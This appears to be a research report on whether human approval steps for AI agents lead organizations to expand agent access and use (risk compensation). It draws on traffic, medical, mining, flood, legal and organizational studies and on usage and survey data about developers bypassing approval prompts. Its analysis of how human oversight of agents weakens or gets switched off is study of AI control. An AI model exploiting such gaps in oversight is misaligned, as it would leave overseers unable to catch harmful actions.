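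Their argument applies quite directly to agents. A laboratory test in which reviewers catch 80% of planted dangerous commands resembles a crash test, because the testers choose the commands and how many to include. Incident reports resemble police data, because they omit companies that had no incidents. Neither can show whether the approval step led anyone to deploy more agents.

### Watching how people drive

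Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how people drive. When Newfoundland made seat belts compulsory, their use rose from 16% to 77%, while in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, it hardly changed. Observers in both provinces recorded speeds, the gaps between cars, turns in front of oncoming traffic and stops at amber lights. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation would predict. The comparison with Nova Scotia makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count in Newfoundland alone.

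A Dutch experiment had the opposite result. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* reports that drivers who habitually went without seat belts drove faster, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later after they buckled up at the experimenter's request. Both findings may be right, since even a real change in such drivers could be hard to see in the traffic of a whole province. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment. The article, whose author is convinced that risk compensation is real, says it does not cancel the benefit of protective equipment. For example, American football players take more risks in full gear but still suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it.

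Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers' choices instead of state or national totals. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, but the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers traded the added safety for quicker trips. They inferred this from the lack of a measured benefit, which could also mean that the study had too few crashes to detect one or that the devices worked less well than engineers had hoped. Twenty years later, two of the three researchers warned against most research that uses individual accident data.

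Antilock brakes provide one of the better comparisons. Over three years in Munich, taxis with antilock brakes crashed about as often as otherwise identical taxis without them, and Wilde took this as evidence that their drivers had relied on the brakes and driven less carefully. Motorcycle data suggest that this is not a general rule. In 2010 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found that motorcycle models with antilock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash. Professional drivers with schedules to keep may offset much of the brakes' benefit, while riders who fear falling off may offset little of it, although people who pay extra for antilock brakes may also be more careful riders.

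One would expect racing drivers to respond most strongly to safety measures, since they earn their living by going as fast as they dare. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because riskier driving fully offset their benefit. Econlib reports that in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint increased the number of accidents per race but almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. Counting only crashes would therefore make the restraint look like a failure. An organization using agents would make the same mistake if it treated a rise in minor errors as proof that the approval step had made matters worse.

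### Bicycle helmets

A systematic review by Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, found little support for the argument, often made by critics of compulsory helmets, that cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. Of the 23 relevant studies, 18 did not support the argument, 3 had mixed results and 2 supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than cyclists without, for example by drinking less before a ride or breaking fewer traffic rules.

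Most of these studies cannot test compensation properly because they compare different people. Careful cyclists may be more likely to buy helmets, just as careful companies may be more likely to require approval. Only three studies, which were also the best designed, observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. The reviewers judged that none of them supported the compensation argument.

That judgement depends partly on how the offset is defined. In one of the three studies, by Phillips and colleagues in Norway, people who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without them, while people who did not normally wear them rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues argue that slowing down without a helmet does not show that people speed up when they put one on. That is logically fair, and riders may be slower because an unfamiliar bare head feels strange. But the offset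 compares behaviour with a safeguard to behaviour without it, and by that measure the habitual wearers did ride faster with helmets. A company that has required approval for years is like those habitual wearers. It might not have expanded its agents' access when it introduced the requirement, but it might still restrict that access if it had to drop the requirement.

The two supportive studies came from one laboratory. In the first, drivers left less room when overtaking a cyclist who wore a helmet, by about 8.5 centimetres on average, though critics who re-analysed the data doubted that so small a difference affected safety. If the effect is real, it shows people taking more risk when someone else is protected. In the second, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker told volunteers that they were testing an eye tracker, which was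 mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a balloon-inflating computer task. The helmet gave them no protection in that task, so they were not making the trade that Peltzman described. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded the volunteers of safety and made them bolder in general. The result is weak evidence about how fast people cycle and even weaker evidence about how companies deploy software.

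### HIV prevention drugs

Medicine offers a cleaner test of whether people respond to feeling protected, because doctors can hide from patients whether they are protected. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a course of drugs that HIV-negative people take to avoid infection. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes a review of 18 studies that found no link between PrEP and riskier sex. Most of the studies were randomized trials in which participants knew they might be taking a placebo, so they had little reason to take more risks.

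*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 studies, mainly of men who have sex with men. It excluded blinded trials, so participants knew that they were taking PrEP. The odds of a rectal chlamydia infection were 59% higher with PrEP than without. The odds of any sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher, although that estimate was just compatible with no increase. In studies that ended in 2016 or later, the odds of any such infection were 47% higher, which is some evidence that people responded more as they grew surer that the drug worked. No study found a significant rise in the share of men who ever had sex without a condom, but most found some increase in sex without condoms, such as men having it with more partners.

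People on PrEP visit clinics regularly and have more tests, so a rise in diagnosed infections does not necessarily mean they are taking more risks. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* accounts for this by studying a group of young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles who were tested every six months whether or not they were taking PrEP. While on the drug, they had sex without condoms with an average of 2.5 more partners over six months, but had no more gonorrhoea or chlamydia. Extra testing and prompt treatment at the clinic visits that came with the drug may have made up for the change in behaviour.

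A randomized trial in Senegal found no risk compensation. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, assigned 500 women to immediate or later referral for PrEP. The women had a financial motive to take more risk, because clients pay more for sex without a condom. Yet immediate referral raised the share who reported using condoms with all of their last three clients by 11 percentage points. The trial could analyse only 308 of the women and relied on what they told interviewers three to eight months later, so it cannot rule out a modest drop in condom use. Unlike almost all the traffic studies, it had a randomly assigned comparison group.

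PrEP also shows why a safeguard's strength matters. *Questioning risk compensation* puts the drug's effectiveness at above 99%. By the break-even formula, people would have to increase their exposure to HIV about a hundredfold to lose the benefit, which is hard to imagine. But the drug does not prevent other sexually transmitted infections, so any increase in risky sex adds to them in full. Similarly, reviewers who approve an agent's actions may be good at stopping one kind of error but miss another, such as a slow leak of data through commands that look routine. Wider use of agents would then add little harm of the first kind and a great deal of the second.

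### When people are likely to compensate

These results vary too much for one typical offset to be of much use, so it is more useful to predict when people will compensate. According to Vrolix's summary, Hedlund proposed in a 2000 lecture that people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure if they don't notice it, it doesn't affect them, they have no motive to behave differently or they aren't free to do so.

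An approval step is highly noticeable because developers may see its prompts dozens of times a day and managers see it in written policies and contracts. A rule that silently blocks certain commands is easier to forget, so by this condition it should cause less compensation. People may also stop noticing a change once it becomes familiar. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, road casualties dropped sharply, apparently because drivers felt less safe, but returned to their earlier level as people got used to the change.

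The second condition covers both the physical and the mental effects of a measure. An approval prompt interrupts the developer's work, which tends to reduce agent use, but it may also reassure the developer that nothing will happen without permission. Managers get the reassurance without the interruptions. Because they also control how much access agents have and how much they are used, compensation in those areas seems more likely than individual developers' experience would suggest.

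Companies usually have a motive to give agents more work, because doing so saves money and time. The motive weakens when a company has no more suitable work to hand over, or when it would have to pay for a serious mistake itself.

Some of the people involved are freer to change their behaviour than others. Administrators can widen an agent's access even where developers cannot, and regulators seldom decide how many agents a company may run. Employers can require developers to answer each approval prompt, but getting them to read it is much harder, and scrutiny is hard to control at every other level of the organization too.

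An approval step looks like a strong candidate for compensation under these four conditions, but they don't predict how large the response will be. Hedlund also didn't develop them for organizations, where different people may meet different conditions.

Other researchers suggest that how much people adapt to a safety measure depends on the feedback it gives them. Vrolix describes work by Lund and O'Neill, who argued that drivers adapt more to equipment that prevents crashes than to equipment that limits injuries. Drivers can feel better brakes at every stop, but an airbag does nothing until a crash. Potter found the reverse in Formula One, where drivers responded more to changes in their chance of dying if they crashed. An approval step is meant to prevent accidents. Reviewers see the prompt every time but rarely learn whether they were right to approve, so the feeling of protection can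 grow without evidence that the step works.

### The miners' safety lamp

The miners' safety lamp resembles the case of AI agents more closely than most of these studies do, because mine owners decided where to dig and miners faced the danger. Early nineteenth-century miners worked by candlelight in tunnels that could fill with firedamp, an explosive gas that is mostly methane. Humphry Davy's lamp, which came into use in 1816, surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze that drew off enough heat to keep the flame from igniting the gas outside.

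A House of Commons committee on mining accidents reported in 1835 that deaths in the coalfields of Durham and Northumberland had risen by a fifth after the safety lamp came into use, from 447 in the 18 years before it to 538 in the 18 years after. The committee offered several explanations: the region was producing much more coal, owners were using the lamp to work seams that had previously been too gassy to mine, and people had come to believe that the old precautions were less necessary. In this report's terms, volume and access had grown and scrutiny had fallen.

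These figures are weak evidence of the lamp's effect. The committee had no comparable coalfield without the lamp, and it did not adjust its totals for the number of miners or the amount of coal. If output rose by more than a fifth, deaths per ton fell. Demand for coal was also growing for reasons unrelated to the lamp, and deeper shafts brought their own dangers. A few disasters also dominate the totals. One explosion at Felling in 1812 killed 92 people, about as many as the difference between the two periods.

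The evidence that the safety lamp led owners to open new seams is stronger than the evidence about its effect on deaths. Owners had avoided certain seams because of the gas and opened them once the lamp seemed to make the work possible, a decision that is hard to explain without it. Nobody can recover how many miners the lamp saved in seams that were already open, so the deaths in the new seams could have offset some of that benefit, all of it, or more than all of it. A damaged gauze or a strong draught could also let the flame through, and owners who trusted the lamp in the gassiest seams were relying on it where a failure would do the most damage.

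### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low-lying land. It makes the land behind it more attractive to build on, so a flood that gets past it destroys more than it would have before the levee was built. The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood defences in the United States were encouraging people to settle on floodplains, and researchers now call this the levee effect.

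By the break-even formula, a levee that cuts expected flood losses by 90% loses all its benefit once the property behind it is worth ten times as much as before. Floods also become rarer but more destructive, so a town that used to have a minor flood every few years may go decades without one and then lose whole neighbourhoods in a night. Residents have no reason to doubt the levee during the years without floods, which is when most of the building takes place.

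Governments build levees to protect places that are already valuable or that they expect to grow, so this land would often have gained more houses than unprotected land even without a levee. Growth behind a levee therefore does not prove that the levee caused it. A good study would compare similar stretches of floodplain with and without levees over decades.

Planning records can give more direct evidence of intent. When the US Army Corps of Engineers justified new hurricane defences for New Orleans in the 1960s, most of the benefits it counted came from development that the defences would make possible, not from protecting existing buildings. The expansion was part of the case for the safeguard and could happen without anyone feeling overconfident.

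Rules can have the same effect. In the United States, owners with federally backed mortgages must insure homes in officially mapped flood zones. This requirement generally lapses behind a levee that meets the federal standard, which is protection against a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one larger flood is about 26%. The exemption removes one of the costs of living behind the levee, whether or not buyers know about this risk.

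To estimate the offset, researchers would also have to know where the new residents would otherwise have lived. A family that moves behind the levee adds to flood losses if it would have bought a house on a hill, but not if it would have bought on another, unprotected floodplain, in which case the levee may have made it safer.

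## Why an approval step can make organizations willing to deploy

An approval step could make an organization willing to deploy an AI agent it would otherwise have kept out, or to give an existing agent more to do. Similarly, mine owners dug into gassy seams once they had the safety lamp, and people built on floodplains once there were levees. An approval step might make the deployment acceptable to outsiders, make it legal, provide someone to blame, make people feel in control, or create a margin of safety that a busy organization then uses up. Nearly all the evidence comes from government algorithms, transport accidents and laboratory experiments, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

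### Winning acceptance

A public agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. This is legitimation, which means making a deployment acceptable to regulators, managers or the public by pointing to a human check. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments depend heavily on such promises and that officials usually can't keep them.

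Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and the manuals for some disputed risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion and can overrule the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should have the authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works and weigh other information.

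Green first objects that people are bad at checking algorithms. They tend to defer to automated advice even after training, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. For instance, many US judges override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also argues that policymakers who trust the human check stop asking whether the algorithm is good enough to use, so courts and welfare offices adopt flawed algorithms that the check doesn't make safe.

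His main example is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis objected that his sentencing judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in these scores, but allowed judges to use them if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He argues that if the court would have rejected COMPAS without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for accepting it with that oversight.

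Officials elsewhere have made similar arguments. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and its human services department said the score would do little harm because staff were willing to use their own discretion. Austria's employment service praises its algorithm for being objective and precise, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when people object to it.

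These cases show officials defending an algorithm by pointing to a human check, but not what they would have done without one. Wisconsin was never likely to let a computer sentence defendants, so the realistic alternative was for judges to sentence without a score. This supports Green's view that judicial discretion allowed COMPAS to be used in court, but that view is an inference from the court's reasoning. Allegheny County's promise also had some basis, since an evaluation Green cites found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

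Green concedes that effective oversight might be a fair compromise between an algorithm's benefits and its risks. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to describe what effective oversight would involve. They would judge it by how much it reduces harm, and they want organizations to give reviewers enough time, training and authority to intervene. Other staff would look for patterns across many decisions, which a person approving one at a time can't see. Like Green, Gaube and colleagues worry that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

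Green would object to some systems even with better oversight. If reviewers corrected every false match from a police facial recognition system, the system would still extend surveillance, and its critics would find it harder to oppose. This concern matters less for a coding agent, where the main worry is mistakes, than for an agent that monitors employees, where some people object to the monitoring itself.

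As an alternative, Green proposes that agencies write a report before they use an algorithm, explaining why it suits the decision. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, automation would be most appropriate where decisions follow fixed rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, and least appropriate where officials must judge an individual's circumstances. If the agency planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would have to show by experiment that they could, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. Without such evidence, everyone would assume that the oversight did not work. The public or an elected body would then review the report and could reject the proposal, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology.

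A company could borrow the first part of this proposal by measuring its reviewers' catch rate before connecting an agent to anything important. The second part has no obvious equivalent, since customers do not vote on a company's software. Testing would also have to be quick, because AI developers release new models every few months and a study of reviewers working with one model could be out of date before the company acted on it.

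### What the law permits

A human check can also change which legal rules apply. For example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or explicitly agreed to by the person. A company that cannot use an exception can instead add a person to the process, so that the decision is no longer solely automated.

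The article, read literally, would let a company comply by having an employee click "approve" all day, and Green warns that it may encourage this. Regulators and courts have tried to prevent it. European data protection authorities say that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Uber told an Amsterdam appeal court that its staff reviewed decisions to remove drivers it suspected of fraud, but in 2023 the court found the review little more than symbolic. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, said it only supplied scores and left decisions to the banks, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that same year that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

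Regulators' guidance also treats constant agreement with the computer as a sign that the human is not really deciding. That suspicion is reasonable, but agreement becomes a less reliable sign as systems improve, because even a careful reviewer would seldom disagree with a very accurate system.

The UK has reduced the incentive to add a human reviewer. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies can now make most significant decisions entirely by computer if they provide certain safeguards: they must inform the people affected and let them comment, challenge the decision and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision still counts as automated unless it has "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations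 about what that means. A British lender that meaningfully involves a reviewer therefore doesn't have to offer these safeguards, but in most cases it could have automated the decision anyway.

The EU's AI Act treats human involvement differently. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that sorts job applications or scores loan applicants. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the draft confirms that involving a person does not affect whether a system is high-risk. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that oversight changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it.

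The European Commission's *Employment* page applies this reasoning to hiring. It classifies a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is still a main input to their decision. It also classifies background-check software as high-risk, because even when a person formally reviews the applicants, the software's risk labels may have removed some of them from consideration before anyone opens their files.

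A company cannot escape the Act's high-risk rules just by having someone approve the AI's output at the end. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four ways to qualify: the system can perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, look for patterns in past human decisions, or prepare material for a later assessment. A tool that schedules interviews qualifies, for example. Human review is part of only the pattern-finding exemption, which requires that the system not replace or influence an earlier human assessment without human review.

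Article 14 makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

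Neither article applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them.

| Provision | What involving a person changes | Position in December 2026 |
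|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Lifts the restriction, if the person has real influence | In force |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Removes the duty to offer safeguards, if involvement is meaningful | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | Final approval alone does not earn an exemption | Applies from December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14 | Oversight is compulsory for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

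The law therefore gives companies a reason to add human approval, but only for some agents. None of these provisions covers an agent that fixes bugs in a website, so a company's lawyers would have no reason under them to ask for an approval prompt. An agent that screens job applicants is different. Data Protection Report notes that an organization that creates such an agent can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act, which are heavier than an ordinary user's. Even for these agents, the provisions show only that companies have an incentive to add a person. Nobody seems to have measured how many automated systems exist because a company did so.

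### Someone to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator in Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) absorbs the blame, which limits the damage to the system and the organization behind it. An employee who approved an agent's disastrous command is easy to blame because the approval is on record.

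In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misclassified her, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Accident investigators also criticized Uber, which had cut the operators in each car from two to one and did little to check that they were watching the road.

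Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the technology's suppliers also blamed the officers. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers had more say than any detective over whether Detroit used it.

Blaming the operator could weaken an organization's reasons to take care. Htin uses a common test of negligence, the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a company could spend $10,000 to remove a 5% chance of a $1 million loss. The precaution is worth $50,000, so the company should take it. But if the company expects others to bear nine-tenths of the loss, the precaution is worth only $5,000 to it, and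 it saves money by skipping the precaution.

Employers usually cannot shift that much of the cost. In most legal systems a company must compensate people its employees injure through carelessness at work, so it still has to pay even if it blames a reviewer. In 2024 Detroit paid the arrested man $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. Blaming the reviewer is more useful against criminal charges, bad publicity and awkward questions from the board. A software supplier may gain more than an employer does, since the reviewer works for its customer.

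The known cases also concern blame after an accident. Such blame could encourage deployment only if managers expected to be able to blame the reviewer and took more risk as a result, and these cases don't establish that they did. Reviewers may also expect to be blamed. An employee who expects to lose her job over one bad approval has good reason to refuse doubtful requests or insist that the agent have less access.

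Htin would counter the incentive by shifting legal duty to the companies that use AI systems and the developers that build them. A company would be negligent if it put a person in charge of an AI system without a workable interface or training in how the system fails. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognized safety standard. A company could then no longer defend itself simply by proving that a human had been present.

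### The feeling of control

People may also use an imperfect system more readily when they have some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' standardized test scores. Participants could use their own judgement or a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Of those who would have to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose it. About three quarters chose it in the groups that could either adjust each prediction by up to 10 points or change half of the predictions freely.

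A second experiment varied the amount of control. When participants could not change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it. About 70% did when they could adjust the predictions by 10, 5 or only 2 points. A two-point adjustment makes very little difference to a model with errors that large. Participants wanted some control but seemed to care little about how much.

If managers respond in the same way, a token approval step could encourage as much deployment as a thorough one. If a company's exposure grew by about half, as in the increase from 47% to 70%, the approval step would have to stop about a third of the harm just to keep total harm from rising.

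But the participants who chose the model were right to, because its predictions were better than their own. Having a little control helped them overcome an unjustified distrust. Many companies may distrust agents in the same way, and they benefit if an approval step gets them to try a good one.

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, found a case in which control led people to take more risk. They invited students at Carnegie Mellon University to fill in profiles for a new networking website. They told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group was less willing to answer sensitive questions, even though its risk of exposure was half as large, with chance deciding whose answers appeared.

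In another of their experiments, some participants gave permission to publish an answer simply by answering the question, while others also had to tick a box. The box offered extra protection, since participants could answer and leave it blank, but those who had it released more sensitive information. The researchers attribute this to people focusing on whether they control the release of information and neglecting what others might do with it afterwards. Approval prompts encourage the same mistake, because a user controls whether a command runs but may not know what it will do.

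The website experiment has another possible explanation, which is that a site that publishes profiles at random may have seemed badly run. A student's decision about how to fill in a form is also very different from a company's decision about whether to connect an agent to its payroll. And a manager who never sees an approval prompt hears about the control only second-hand, perhaps from a supplier's brochure, which could make it more or less reassuring.

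### Pressure to produce more

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how an organization can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a big risk. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers find cheaper methods to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ones to avoid overwork. Both kinds of change tend to move the organization closer to an accident. Safety campaigns push the other way, but they compete with pressures that people feel every day.

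Having several safeguards can hide this drift. Suppose a company uses approval prompts and also limits what its agents can reach. A reviewer stops reading the prompts to save time, and nothing goes wrong because the limits block the worst commands. A manager in another department then loosens the limits to speed up a project, confident that reviewers check everything. Each decision seems sensible to the person making it, but relies on a safeguard that the other decision weakens.

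One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left harbour with its bow doors open and capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. The company wanted its ships to leave promptly, and its managers had rejected captains' requests for a light on the bridge showing whether the doors were closed.

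The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company can rely on a human safeguard without making sure that it works. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new flight-control system. Boeing told regulators that the system had performed well in a military aircraft, although the new version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Boeing also assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within about four seconds, but a congressional investigation later found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Two crashes killed 346 people. A company makes a similar untested assumption when it expands its AI agents' access because it expects reviewers to catch mistakes.

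Drift counts as an offset only to the extent that an approval step increases it. An approval step could do so by giving an organization more room to cut corners before an accident happens. The ferry and 737 MAX cases don't show how often this occurs. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody knows exactly where the boundary is until an organization has crossed it, and almost any shortcut looks like drift after an accident.

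Rasmussen doubted that widening the safety margin would help for long, because the same pressures would erode it. He preferred to make the boundary visible so that people could learn to work near it safely. For agents, that would mean telling managers how many harmful actions their reviewers miss. Without that information, a company might count its approvals carefully and never learn whether they prevent any harm. Kroll and colleagues' warning about people who treat risk management as an end in itself could then apply to approval steps too.

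### When wider use is the purpose

Defenders of approval steps can accept all of this and reply that the steps are meant to widen use. A hospital that lets an agent draft prescriptions only because a pharmacist checks each one is using the pharmacist sensibly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page openly gives the EU's AI policies both aims, to protect safety and fundamental rights and to strengthen "uptake, investment and innovation". On this view, a safeguard that leaves organizations as reluctant to use agents as before has failed at one of its two aims.

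The reply is right about many deployments. Suppose an agent would produce $3,000 of value a month but cause $5,000 of harm if nobody checked it. A sensible company would not use it. If reviewers stop 80% of the harm, $1,000 remains and the company gains $2,000 a month, leaving aside the cost of the reviewers' time. The approval step makes the agent worth deploying, even though deploying it raises the company's exposure to potential harm from nothing to $5,000 a month.

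Now suppose the company believes that its reviewers stop 80% of the harm, but they actually stop 20%. It still deploys the agent, but suffers $4,000 of harm and loses $1,000 a month. The agent is worth using only if reviewers stop more than 40% of the harm. Because the company expands its use of the agent in both cases, a rise in agent use is not enough to tell whether the approval step has helped or misled the company.

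The reply therefore works best for organizations that adjust their use of agents to how much their reviewers catch. Several of the routes described here do not depend on the catch rate, and a company that expands its use of agents for those reasons would expand as much with a rate of 20% as with one of 80%. An official can reassure the public with a human check that catches nothing, an employer can blame a reviewer who never had time to read, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were as content with two points of control as with ten.

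## How much access and work agents are given

Developers gave coding agents more freedom and more work between late 2025 and late 2026. Usage records from Anthropic and Microsoft measure part of this growth, and two surveys asked developers what makes them willing to allow it. Almost none of this evidence compares people who had an approval step with similar people who didn't, so it is weak evidence about whether approval steps contributed to the growth.

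### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy remains the largest source on what users let an agent do. Its main finding was that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically about twice as often as newer users, but also interrupt the agent more.

A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed during the study, perhaps because an influx of cautious new users hid any change among existing ones. Only the longest turns, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length by January 2026, and they then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests they shortened because the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and because people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

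Reliance on approval prompts can't directly explain the rise in automatic approval, because the users who gave the agent the most freedom had turned the prompts off. But the prompts may have contributed to that decision. A new user who approves hundreds of requests without trouble may conclude that the agent is safe and stop checking. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if one request in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 61% chance that a run of 500 contains no harmful ones. An approval step that worked like a trial period could therefore lead users to give agents more access even after it had stopped protecting anyone. Anthropic's data can't be used to test this, since all new users started with the prompts on by default.

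The study also sampled about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the actions and judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest work (87%). If human checks were encouraging companies to hand over more ambitious tasks, one might expect more involvement in complex work. However, approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which could hide such an effect. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

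### Rules that switch off the prompts

Settings files show what users have permanently exempted from approval. According to Anthropic's August post on auto mode, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. The share of users with handwritten rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

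62% of users had bypassed the approval prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for replacing the prompts with auto mode, but they come from users' settings rather than self-reports.

Standing rules that let an agent run some commands without approval widen its access, but they don't show that the approval step has backfired. Without that step, the agent would have run all of these commands without asking. A standing rule removes only some of the approval requests, so it can undo the safeguard's benefit but can't, on its own, make things worse than having no safeguard.

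Suppose reviewers stop 80% of the harm in the requests they see, but a quarter of the exposure now bypasses them. The overall catch rate falls to 60%, and exposure has to grow only two and a half times, instead of five, to cancel the benefit. Backfire becomes possible if a manager who still believes in the 80% connects the agent to more systems. (A quarter of sessions need not mean a quarter of the exposure. People may turn off prompts mostly in isolated test environments, where there is little to damage, or mostly for long and ambitious jobs, where there is a lot.)

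### What would make developers grant more

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on developers' reasons. The researchers surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, recruiting 124 through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a paid survey platform. These totals exclude almost two-thirds of the submissions, which the researchers discarded as incomplete, careless, duplicated or otherwise suspect. Nearly two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States. The sample isn't representative of developers, and the researchers didn't intend it to be.

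Respondents rated how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of task, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. The kind of task explained only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences in how much freedom developers give agents in general explained 27.6%. This is some evidence against the idea that people carefully match an agent's freedom to the risk, although the kind of task is only a rough guide to how much damage an agent could do.

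An open question then asked what would make respondents willing to grant more autonomy. Wu and colleagues sorted the 175 usable answers into four overlapping groups:

- Reliable (66%): the agent gets the work right and checks it.
- Observable (35%): it shows what it is doing and why.
- Bounded (34%): it works within permissions, approval checkpoints and limits on sensitive data.
- Reversible (19%): people can limit or undo the damage from its mistakes.

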